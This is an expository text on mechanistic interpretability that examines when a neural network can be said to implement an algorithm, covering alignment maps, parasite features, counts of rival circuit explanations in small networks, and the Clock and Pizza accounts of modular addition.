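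We can still translate this circuit into the equality algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. Since D₁ records the first relation and D₂ records whether the two relations agree, comparing them recovers the second relation. For (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair is unequal. We can also translate back, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂.

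Interventions become more complicated under this translation. Setting B₁ to 0 must leave B₂ unchanged and make R equal to 1 exactly when B₂ is 0. To do this in the circuit, we set D₁ to 0 and replace D₂'s mechanism with the rule "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ, otherwise 0". On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the circuit then gives D₁ = 0, D₂ = 1 and R = 1, which translates back to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and R = 1. The equality algorithm gives the same values after the same intervention. The equation holds only because we allowed an intervention to rewrite a mechanism.

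Many people would deny that this circuit runs the equality algorithm, since the variable for the first pair does nothing. Geiger and colleagues allow for this judgement by defining implementation relative to a class C of permitted translations. A system L implements an algorithm H, relative to C, if some translation in C turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. If C contains only the identity, which changes nothing, implementation is the same as constructive abstraction. If C is the class of linear functions, translations may multiply variables by constants and add the results, which includes rotating and stretching. This class excludes our translation of the circuit, because the formula for B₂, 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, contains a product of two variables.

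Choosing C therefore means choosing which labelling schemes are legitimate. This definition relates two models, so a claim about a brain also depends on how we first describe the brain as a causal model. The program that runs an artificial network already provides such a description, in terms of activations and weights.

### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if C contains every translation that works one layer at a time. They call these translations alignment maps. To intervene, we convert a layer's activations into the new variables, replace the ones that stand for some variable of the algorithm, convert back, and let the network continue. The replacement values must come from running the network on other inputs, possibly with earlier interventions of the same kind. The inputs and outputs keep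 their ordinary reading, and we take the output to be the network's most probable answer.

Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, with that output strictly ahead of the others.
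- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one unit for each variable and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which it matches the network for all the permitted interventions.

The trick in the proof works even for a single layer. Suppose a network solves the equality task for all sixteen possible inputs, and one of its hidden layers has two units and a different state for each input. We number the inputs 1 to 16 and choose an alignment map that re-expresses the layer's state on input j as the pair (j, j), so that each new variable identifies the input by itself. The first variable stands for B₁, which we read by looking up the input with that number and checking whether its first two entries are equal.

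Now we take the first variable from input i and put it into a run on input j. The variables become (i, j). When i ≠ j, no input produces this pair, so we are still free to choose which activations it corresponds to. We work out the algorithm's answer for input j with B₁ set to its value for input i, then choose activations that make the rest of the network give this answer. We do this for each of the 240 mixed pairs, always choosing activations we have not used before.

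The construction doesn't depend on what B₁ means. Suppose an algorithm solves the equality task but also tests twice whether the number assigned to its input is prime, and reverses its answer if the tests disagree. In a normal run the tests always agree, so its answers are correct. We can make the same layer implement this algorithm by letting B₁ stand for the result of the first test. If we replace that result with the one for another input, the tests may disagree, and when they do, we choose activations that lead to the reversed answer.

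Because the inputs are countable, a single real number can identify each one, even if there are infinitely many. No layer loses information, so we can get such a number from each layer and use it to work out every variable of the algorithm. The assumption about reachable outputs provides activations for the mixed combinations. Since the wanted output is strictly ahead, it stays ahead under small changes to the activations, so we can always choose activations that are not already in use.

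To handle several layers, the proof repeats the construction in each one, starting from the first hidden layer. Each variable goes in a later layer than the variables it depends on. The spare unit in each layer keeps a record of the base and earlier interventions while we replace the other new variables. For runs without interventions, the proof relies on the assumption that the network solves the task, because the alignment map can't change the answer there.

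### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to algorithms that compute the same function as the network, since inputs and outputs keep their ordinary reading. It therefore doesn't show that every network implements every algorithm. For example, it doesn't show that a network that compares pairs implements an algorithm for sorting lists. But it does allow the steps between input and output to be arbitrary, and those steps are what distinguish selection sort from mergesort.

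The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built equality network, because the network loses information. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce identical activations in both hidden layers. An algorithm could first copy A₁ and then use the copy to compare the first pair. If we run this algorithm on (0, 0, 0, 0) and set the copy to 1, its answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the network, swapping hidden activations between the two inputs changes nothing, because the activations are already the same. So no alignment map, however complicated, makes this network implement that algorithm.

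Many practical networks probably preserve the information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely do so before training, assuming that weights and activations can be any real numbers. In the smaller networks they studied, they found no two inputs that produced the same activations. The requirement that every output be reachable can fail, because a language model's last layer may be too limited to make every word the most probable, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

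The proof assumes that activations are real numbers, which is a substantial idealisation. A 16-bit activation can take only 65,536 values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word texts, so a single activation can't identify every text. We could spread the record over many units, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee enough spare units. The proof therefore covers only an idealised network, although finite networks may still allow many similar constructions.

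### A stronger argument than the rock

The usual reply to Putnam, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) repeats, is that a system must also match the algorithm in circumstances that did not arise. Under the alignment maps in Theorem 1, the system does so for every input and every permitted intervention. It also matches the algorithm component by component, because each of the algorithm's variables has its own new variable, which we can change alone or together with others. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

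The theorem's maps don't meet Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, since each new variable can depend on every unit in its layer. Someone could reject all translations and require a separate set of units for each variable. The proof would then fail, but this rule would also exclude trained networks that spread a variable over many units, including the one whose equality algorithm appeared only after a rotation.

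Each new variable contains a complete record of its layer, much like the regions in Chalmers's example that keep copying one another. Chalmers could dismiss his example as physically impossible, but that reply doesn't apply to a mathematical network whose activations have unlimited precision.

Anderson and Piccinini require a physical state to be exactly as informative as the computational state it stands for. This condition excludes the alignment map for the sixteen inputs, because the entire input can be inferred from the variable for B₁. But it also excludes the natural labelling of the hand-built network. If h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, we can infer that the first pair was 1 and 0, whereas from B₁ = 0 we can infer only that the two values differ. A usable version of the condition would have to allow some extra information and specify how much.

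### Restricting the maps to linear ones

In practice, researchers most commonly allow only linear maps, and often only rotations or other orthogonal maps, which preserve distances. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still describes the standard method as a search for a few directions in a layer such that swapping the activations along them produces the algorithm's outputs.

Requiring the map to be linear blocks the proof of Theorem 1. A linear map's values on sixteen linearly independent states of a sixteen-unit layer determine its values on all the others, so we can no longer choose a convenient place for each mixed combination. Linearity is also a reasonable requirement because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of activations, and so can easily use information that the previous layer encodes linearly. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they look for linear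 relations between brain recordings and a model's variables.

However, the reason doesn't show that every variable a network uses is linear. According to Geiger and colleagues, Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. A search limited to linear representations would miss a variable that these networks use. Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, but what qualifies as a case depends partly on what counts as linear. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one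 dimension.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss a network's algorithm if we allow only linear maps, but allowing all maps lets us find almost any algorithm we look for. They advise using only linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

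In a sequel, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) weaken the case for linear maps further. They imagine a language model that correctly continues singular subjects with "is" and plural ones with "are". They add a unit g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. No later layer receives input from g, so it can't influence the verb.

Suppose the verb depends on another variable n, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. We define u = g and v = n − g. This map is linear and invertible, since n = v + u. For "The man next to the counter", let g = −1 and n = −1, so v = 0. A sentence about a woman has u = 1. If we put this value into the sentence about the man and keep v = 0, n becomes 1 and the model continues with "are". Changing u changes n here only because we defined v as n − g and kept it fixed, so the intervention makes the model appear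 to use gender to choose the verb when the verb depends on n.

The general result needs a direction that separates the inputs into two classes and a direction that steers the output. In the example, these are g and n. If we define v = n − mg for some multiplier m, a swap changes n by m times the difference in g. Swaps between the classes must push the state past the steering threshold, while swaps within a class must not. Let each class lie more than a from zero along the separating direction, and let s be the largest difference within a class. Along the steering direction, let t be the threshold, e the largest distance of any state from zero, and d the smallest distance of any state from a threshold. We then need 2am to exceed e + t, and sm to stay below d. A suitable multiplier exists if

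> (e + t) / 2a < d / s.

*Parasite Features* proves that under this condition an invertible linear map can join the two directions, whether or not the network does. If the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, the match is complete. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter assumptions, because a rotation can't stretch the activations to obtain a large multiplier. With directions at right angles, the multiplier is at most one half. The paper also reports linear maps of this kind in trained language models, so the problem isn't confined to artificial examples.

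It is harder to say what makes such a match false. *Parasite Features* describes an earlier dispute in which Makelov and others objected to interventions that use directions the network doesn't use, and Wu and others replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along such a direction. *Parasite Features* argues instead that the match is false because it joins two directions that the network handles independently. It gives two signs of independence: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't change how the other affects the output. But it acknowledges that independence is difficult to define in general, and interchange accuracy can't settle the question because the false match already passes that test.

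Some changes of variables don't raise this problem. In the equality network, we could replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, and the new pair would still determine B₁. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on given groups of variables. We can use such a result to show that two schemes are equivalent, but it assumes that we already have the right groups.

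### Accepting the implementations without the explanations

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to place no restriction on C and to accept all these implementations as real. They start from the interventionist view of causal explanation, on which a good explanation lets us work out how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. With an alignment map, we can do this perfectly for questions about the algorithm. We can find which activations to set for any change to the algorithm's variables, and we can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. Geiger and colleagues also compare Theorem 1 with proofs, usually regarded as informative, that any agent with certain abilities must have a corresponding internal structure.

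But in the sixteen-input example, this control comes from a table we wrote. We worked out the algorithm's answer for all 240 mixed pairs, then found activations that produced it. Someone could use the table to control the network without learning anything about how the network compares pairs. The table has the same defect as labelling the robot's states with the direction a wall-follower would go next, because the labelling scheme carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues liken the construction to extreme overfitting.

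Geiger and colleagues agree that many of these implementations explain little. They think it would be hard to demand more than a causal match if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But we almost always want more, such as what the system will do with inputs we haven't tried, and an arbitrary map may not help us predict that. An implementation can be useless as an explanation even without an exotic map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

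The choice between restricting C and accepting every implementation is therefore partly about whether to apply the standard to implementation or to explanation. Someone who admits only linear maps says that a network doesn't run the algorithm if the two match only through an arbitrary map. Geiger and colleagues say that it does, but that citing the algorithm doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Their version makes it easier to use different restrictions for different systems, which they expect to be necessary, and it fits the recurrent networks with non-linear codes. But saying that a network runs one algorithm then no longer rules out the others, which is normally why we name an algorithm. If a network implements both the equality algorithm and the one that tests for primes, we need a further reason to explain its success by the equality algorithm.

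The algorithm that matches a network exactly may not be the best explanation of it. Suppose a network solves the equality task except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. The exact match is then a version of the algorithm with an exception for that pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the plain algorithm may still explain more, partly because it is simpler. It also lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal, whereas under the version with the exception the network makes no mistake.

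## Controlled experiments that count the explanations of a small network

Theorem 1 proves that a network can have alignment maps to many different algorithms, but it doesn't establish how many explanations meet the criteria researchers use in practice. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one.

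Méloux and colleagues asked whether the criteria are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets them. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. They think researchers tend to take identifiability for granted, for example when they announce that they have found "the circuit" behind some behaviour. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed, so that two explanations couldn't differ merely because they answered different questions. They counted two explanations as incompatible if these named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

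### Finding a circuit first or an algorithm first

Researchers look for a network's algorithm in two main ways. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test a circuit, they remove everything else from the network and check whether the remaining units and connections still give the same outputs. To interpret it, they choose a cut-off for each unit, count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and then name the logic gate that the unit computes. An interpretation is consistent if each unit's value always follows from the values of the units that feed into it.

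Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for units that could represent its variables. They test each proposed match with interchange interventions. A match is perfect if the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output after every swap.

A large network has too many circuits and matches to check, so researchers use shortcuts that find one good candidate but can't show how many others would have passed.

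### One network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues began with a network that computes XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. They tested every circuit in it and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and testing each against the network. Both matched it perfectly, and there were 159 different perfect matches between the algorithms' variables and the network's units. This count includes only what they call minimal mappings, so it leaves out any match that another one already covers.

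These numbers depend on what counts as a different explanation. The paper lists the results for another XOR network of the same size in enough detail to check this. That network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total, and one circuit has only 24.

In that circuit, the two units of the first hidden layer each have three levels of activity. One is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when only one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, it computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The other unit also computes NAND or NOR, depending on its cut-off. This is the ambiguity of Shagrir's three-band gate, but here it arose through training rather than design. In all 24 interpretations, one unit computes NAND and the other computes NOR, and each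 unit computes NAND in 12 of them.

But the 24 interpretations use only six different sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs give every unit the same value on every input, and differ only in which gates they assign to the units. For example, in one interpretation a unit in the second hidden layer computes OR from the NAND unit and the NOR unit, while in another it copies the NAND unit. These descriptions differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens on a normal run because both inputs would have to be 1 and both would have to be 0.

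A researcher could produce this combination by running the network on the inputs 1 and 1 and replacing the NOR unit's activation with its activation on 0 and 0. The later unit would then be either above or below its cut-off, and either result would refute one of the two descriptions. The search for interpretations didn't include such interventions, so part of the large count comes from leaving out evidence that is easy to collect.

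The search that starts from algorithms did include interventions, and it left far fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could compute, and only four of them matched the network perfectly. In words, these are:

| Formula | Number of perfect matches |
|---|---|
| At least one input is 1, and not both | 2 |
| It is false that both or neither are 1 | 2 |
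| Compute XOR, then check again that at least one input is 1 | 4 |
| The same as the previous formula, with 0 and 1 swapped inside | 4 |

The first two formulas also differ only by swapping 0 and 1 in their variables. One uses "at least one" and "not both", while the other uses their opposites, "neither" and "both". Each variable matches the same units as its opposite. If we treat swapping 0 and 1 as just a relabelling, as we could with the gate that computes AND or OR, the four formulas become two and the twelve matches become six.

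Even a count of six explanations supports the claim that the usual criteria don't single out one. Preferring shorter descriptions would rule out the formula that makes a redundant check, but it wouldn't settle which of two units stands for "at least one input is 1", since both choices are equally simple. The enumeration is much weaker evidence that networks have thousands of seriously different explanations.

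### Larger networks and more tasks

A larger network has more places for an algorithm to be, but it also has more units than it needs. If training left most of these idle, the number of explanations might fall. Méloux and colleagues tested this by varying the number of units in each of the two hidden layers and training many networks on simple logic gates:

| | 2 units per hidden layer | 5 units per hidden layer |
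|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. Of the trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are also lower bounds. There were too many circuits to test them all, so the search covered only those that leave out more than 30% of the network.

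The growth comes partly from larger networks having more connections to choose from. A network with one output and two units in each hidden layer has 10 connections, and one with five units in each has 40. The number of possible subsets of connections therefore grows about a billionfold, while the median number of interpretations grows about 24,000-fold. If a circuit still works after we add a connection that makes no difference, both versions are counted separately. The increase in perfect mappings is harder to dismiss because each mapping passed every swap.

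Networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations per task. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer on one to six logic gates in parallel, with a separate output for each gate. The average number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but further changes were not statistically significant. We would expect this if networks with more tasks use their units more efficiently. It suggests that a large network with many tasks may have fewer explanations for its size than these small ones, but the average was still well above one when the decline stopped.

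Other changes to the training helped less. Training to a much lower error somewhat reduced the number of algorithms that matched, but didn't change the number of matches per algorithm. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. It had no significant effect on the number of perfect mappings, which was just under ten with and without noise. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate without training also had several explanations, so the ambiguity isn't a product of training.

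The most obvious limitation is that a function of two binary inputs has only four cases, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. To check a richer task, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST collection of images. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, three layers of three units each, and one output. They couldn't search the whole network, so they recorded the activations in the first three-unit layer and searched only the part from there to the output. That part contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the recorded data.

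If the first part of the network also contains at least one valid circuit, the whole network contains at least 3,209. This shows that a larger set of inputs doesn't by itself narrow the valid circuits to one. But the searched part is hardly bigger than the XOR networks, and the earlier layers may already have separated the two digits, leaving little computation for the last layers. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but reply that if the problem disappears in larger networks, someone has to show why.

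### Alignment maps that can learn the task

In the experiments above, each variable of the algorithm had to match a set of the network's own units. Sutter and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 concerns arbitrary alignment maps, also tested experimentally whether researchers can find such maps in practice.

They used distributed alignment search, which trains the map itself. The researcher chooses which new variables will stand for which variables of the algorithm. Training then adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, until swapping those new variables gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on swaps not used in training.

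Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so the search can only choose units. The linear maps are orthogonal, like rotations. The non-linear maps are small invertible neural networks, which become more flexible as layers are added.

One task was a larger version of the equality task from the previous section, with a list of four numbers in place of each input. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. Three algorithms were tested. The first works out both equalities and then compares them, the second works out only the left equality before the final step, and the third only copies the first list before doing everything else in one step.

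The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, both algorithms that compute equalities matched the earlier layers well, but accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them. With the flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the evidence for this conclusion disappeared.

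The algorithm that copies the first list stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which is about chance for a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map was too small for it, because the network's activations do seem to contain the first list. If so, the algorithm failed because the map had to move a list of four numbers from one run to another, which is much more information than a single "same" or "different". When an algorithm fails with a map of limited size, we therefore shouldn't assume that the network works differently.

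They then used the same method on networks that couldn't do their tasks. For this they also used Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. In one example, Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

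| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with a flexible non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect for two of three algorithms |
| Equality network, untrained | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia with 160 or 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Pythia with 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| Pythia of every size, untrained | No | Nearly perfect |

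An untrained network has random weights, so it doesn't run an algorithm for finding the recipient of a gift in any useful sense. The algorithm must have come from the map. The network's activations still depend on the input, and a flexible map can learn both to extract the order of the names from them and to write back activations that make the network produce the right name.

These results go beyond Theorem 1, which assumes that the network solves the task. Without interventions, an untrained network still gives its usual wrong answer, whatever the map. So these networks match the algorithm only under interventions, and interchange intervention accuracy may not show that the match is incomplete. A researcher can detect this by also running the network on the same inputs without swaps, as Sutter and colleagues do throughout.

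### Ways to tell a discovery from a trained map

One of the simplest controls is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the map does as well there as on the trained network, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what that network learned. The control is less decisive when the untrained network happens to compute the right function, as some did in the enumeration study, because the match could then reflect a real property of the network.

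In a control task, the researcher keeps the network but replaces the algorithm. They invent a variable or an answer that the network would not be expected to use, train a map for it in the same way, and check how well the map does. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 for probes, which are small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. A flexible probe can memorise the right answers, making it seem that the network represents the variable. Sutter and colleagues point out that alignment maps raise the same concern, and that Aryaman Arora and others had already applied the control to causal abstraction in 2024. A map that succeeds on the real task and fails on the control is better evidence than one that succeeds on both.

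We can also test the map on new material. In the experiments with Pythia, the test sentences used names that had appeared in the map's training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of any two names. Similarly, the robot's labelling scheme contained the robot's whole path but had no labels for a new course.

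Finally, we can limit how complicated the map may be, or record how complicated it has to be. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task at about step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfectly accurate before, during and after this change, so its accuracy didn't reveal that the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on. Linear maps approached it only at the end, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

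Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the conclusion that linear maps show what the network really does, though they find it tempting. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they had partly learned the task too. The complexity a map needs is still informative, because a simple map that works only once the network has been trained leaves most of the computation to the network, while a map that needs eight layers may be doing much of it itself. We could count the bits of the map as part of the labelling scheme, as we did for the robot, though the experiments didn't do this.

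### Simple maps that pass on new inputs

*Parasite Features* tests how far simple alignment maps and new inputs protect against false variables. A parasite feature is the false variable that results when an alignment map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues looked for such features in trained language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotate all the activations in a layer, then apply a linear map, which can stretch, to just two of the resulting coordinates.

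The researchers started with the absurd algorithm from the previous section, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. All the subjects were singular, so the correct verb was always singular. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences for a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and tested them on 50 new pairs. In many layers, when they used the maps to swap the supposed gender variable, the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed as the absurd algorithm predicts. Pure rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

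Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, so finding it does no harm, but the next example was plausible. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add the last digits, get 11, and carry a one. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, contains a variable for the carried one. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had proposed this algorithm, but rotations had failed to find the variable. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded on sums they had not been trained on.

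They then repeated the search, but required the swap to change the answer by some number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For n = 7, an algorithm would have to subtract seven when the carried one disappears, which makes no sense as a way to add. The maps still reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every n. They fail this control task because they would have reached high accuracy for the carried one whether or not the model uses such a variable.

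The researchers also treated the two stretched coordinates as a plane. They moved the activations of sums and sentences from the test set to different points on the plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary agreement in number, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two suspicious variables, the inputs of both classes lay in a region where the output doesn't change. One direction separated the classes, but the output changed only along the direction at right angles to it. In normal operation, then, the difference between the classes wouldn't change the output, because only the swap connects the two directions.

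As a further test, *Parasite Features* removed both coordinates from Llama. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 ± 0.13% on average. The model therefore seems to have little need for the supposed carry variable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing these coordinates hurt accuracy slightly more than removing random ones, and because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Parasite Features* also leaves open the possibility that Llama represents the carried one in a non-linear form that these maps can't find.

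Another example shows that testing on new words isn't enough. Llama read short reviews, such as one that calls a concert impressive and rewarding, and had to judge whether the sentiment was positive. The map learned to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On reviews with nouns and adjectives that weren't used in training, swapping the topic made the targeted judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other one, on average. The map succeeded because Llama's activations separate food from entertainment, even for words that weren't in the training examples. Testing on new inputs shows when a map has memorised its training examples, but not when it has linked two unrelated general features.

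In GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, rotations were about as effective as the more flexible maps at making gender control the verb. *Parasite Features* doesn't settle why, but one possibility it mentions is that the rotations found parasite features too.

This problem differs from the one the enumeration study describes. If there were exactly one way to match the carry algorithm to Llama, the explanation would be identifiable but could still be false. A criterion that leaves only one candidate is therefore not necessarily a good criterion.

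### Whether stricter criteria would leave one explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity solves the problem. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. In their experiments, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one.

They find stricter causal requirements more promising. Interchange intervention accuracy tests the units that are part of an explanation and mostly leaves the rest untested. A stricter standard could require an explanation to account for every state of the network, and require anyone who leaves out a unit to show that it makes no difference. They also recommend a framework by Martina Vilas and others, who borrow from cognitive neuroscience the idea that an explanation should pass several kinds of test at several levels.

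The enumeration study applied its criteria separately. It checked the interpretations of circuits without interventions, and it checked the matched algorithms without testing whether their units form a circuit that works alone. It therefore doesn't show how many explanations would meet all the criteria at once. The details of the XOR network suggest that far fewer would, since interventions left only 4 of 56 formulas and one further swap would separate many of the interpretations. More than one could still remain, because a network can contain two units that serve an explanation equally well.

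The set of candidate explanations would also grow if researchers allowed rotations or more flexible maps. The enumeration considered only the network's own units, and these maps would give each algorithm more possible locations in the network, though each additional test would remove some candidates.

### Doing without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues don't insist on a unique explanation. They write that, from a pragmatic point of view, an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict what a network will do, control it, or make decisions, even if other explanations would have served just as well. They cite the dispute between Makelov and Wu, in which Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations their method finds still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think making these aims explicit resolves the disagreement.

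This reply works well for some of the rival explanations. If two units both stand for "at least one input is 1", an engineer who only wants to change the XOR network's answer can use either. But the reply makes an explanation's value depend on how we intend to use it. The map for the carried one gives excellent control over Llama's answers, since swapping the variable changes them by exactly ten. Someone who believed Llama adds using this variable would also predict that it can't carry without it, and removing the coordinates shows that this is wrong. The explanation therefore passes a pragmatic standard that requires only control, as does its counterpart that subtracts seven, but fails one that also requires such predictions to be correct.

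Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists can translate one into the other, so they rarely have to ask which is correct. The comparison fits the XOR formulas that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, but not the interpretations of the same unit as an OR gate and as a copy of the NAND unit, because those predict different results for a swap that anyone with the network could carry out.

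## Networks that add numbers, described by different algorithms

Addition is a good task for telling rival descriptions from compatible ones, because researchers have published several accounts of how networks add, some of them about the same networks.

Two descriptions conflict if, once we fix what their terms refer to, they predict different results for some measurement or intervention. Mergesort and selection sort conflict because they go through different intermediate lists. Two descriptions differ only in level if the more detailed one implies the coarser one. Each state in the detailed description then corresponds to a single state in the coarser one, and if the detailed description is true, so is everything the coarser one predicts. For example, "mergesort" and "an algorithm that splits the list and combines the results" differ only in level.

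### The Clock and the Pizza

In modular addition, we add a and b, divide the sum by p, and keep the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and found that the networks placed each number on a circle and added the angles.

More exactly, a number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The coordinates of a are then (cos wa, sin wa), and the network can find the point for the sum from the identities

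> cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
>
> sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock. Its score is

> Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

The identities multiply a's coordinates by b's. A transformer can form such products in its attention layer, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to the others. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant. The second network's attention layer could add the two points' coordinates but not multiply them. Both networks learned addition modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles.

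To explain the second network, they proposed the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

> midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. A midpoint may be on either side of the centre, so the network needs an absolute value to treat the two sides alike. ReLU units supply this easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting score is

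> Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs. We can see its effect on a dial with twelve numbers and k = 1, using pairs that all add up to 8:

| Inputs | Extra factor | Clock scores for 8 and 9 | Pizza scores for 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.5 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.5 and 0.43 |
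| 1 and 7 | 0 | 1 and 0.87 | 0 and 0 |

For 1 and 7, the Clock gives the right answer, 8, while the Pizza gives all twelve answers a score of 0. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, which add up to 10.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on the circle, but inputs that differ by 29 come close, and for k = 1 their extra factor is only 0.03. For k = 2, the same inputs are almost at the same point, and the factor is 0.999. A network can therefore compensate for the small factor by using several circles and adding up the scores.

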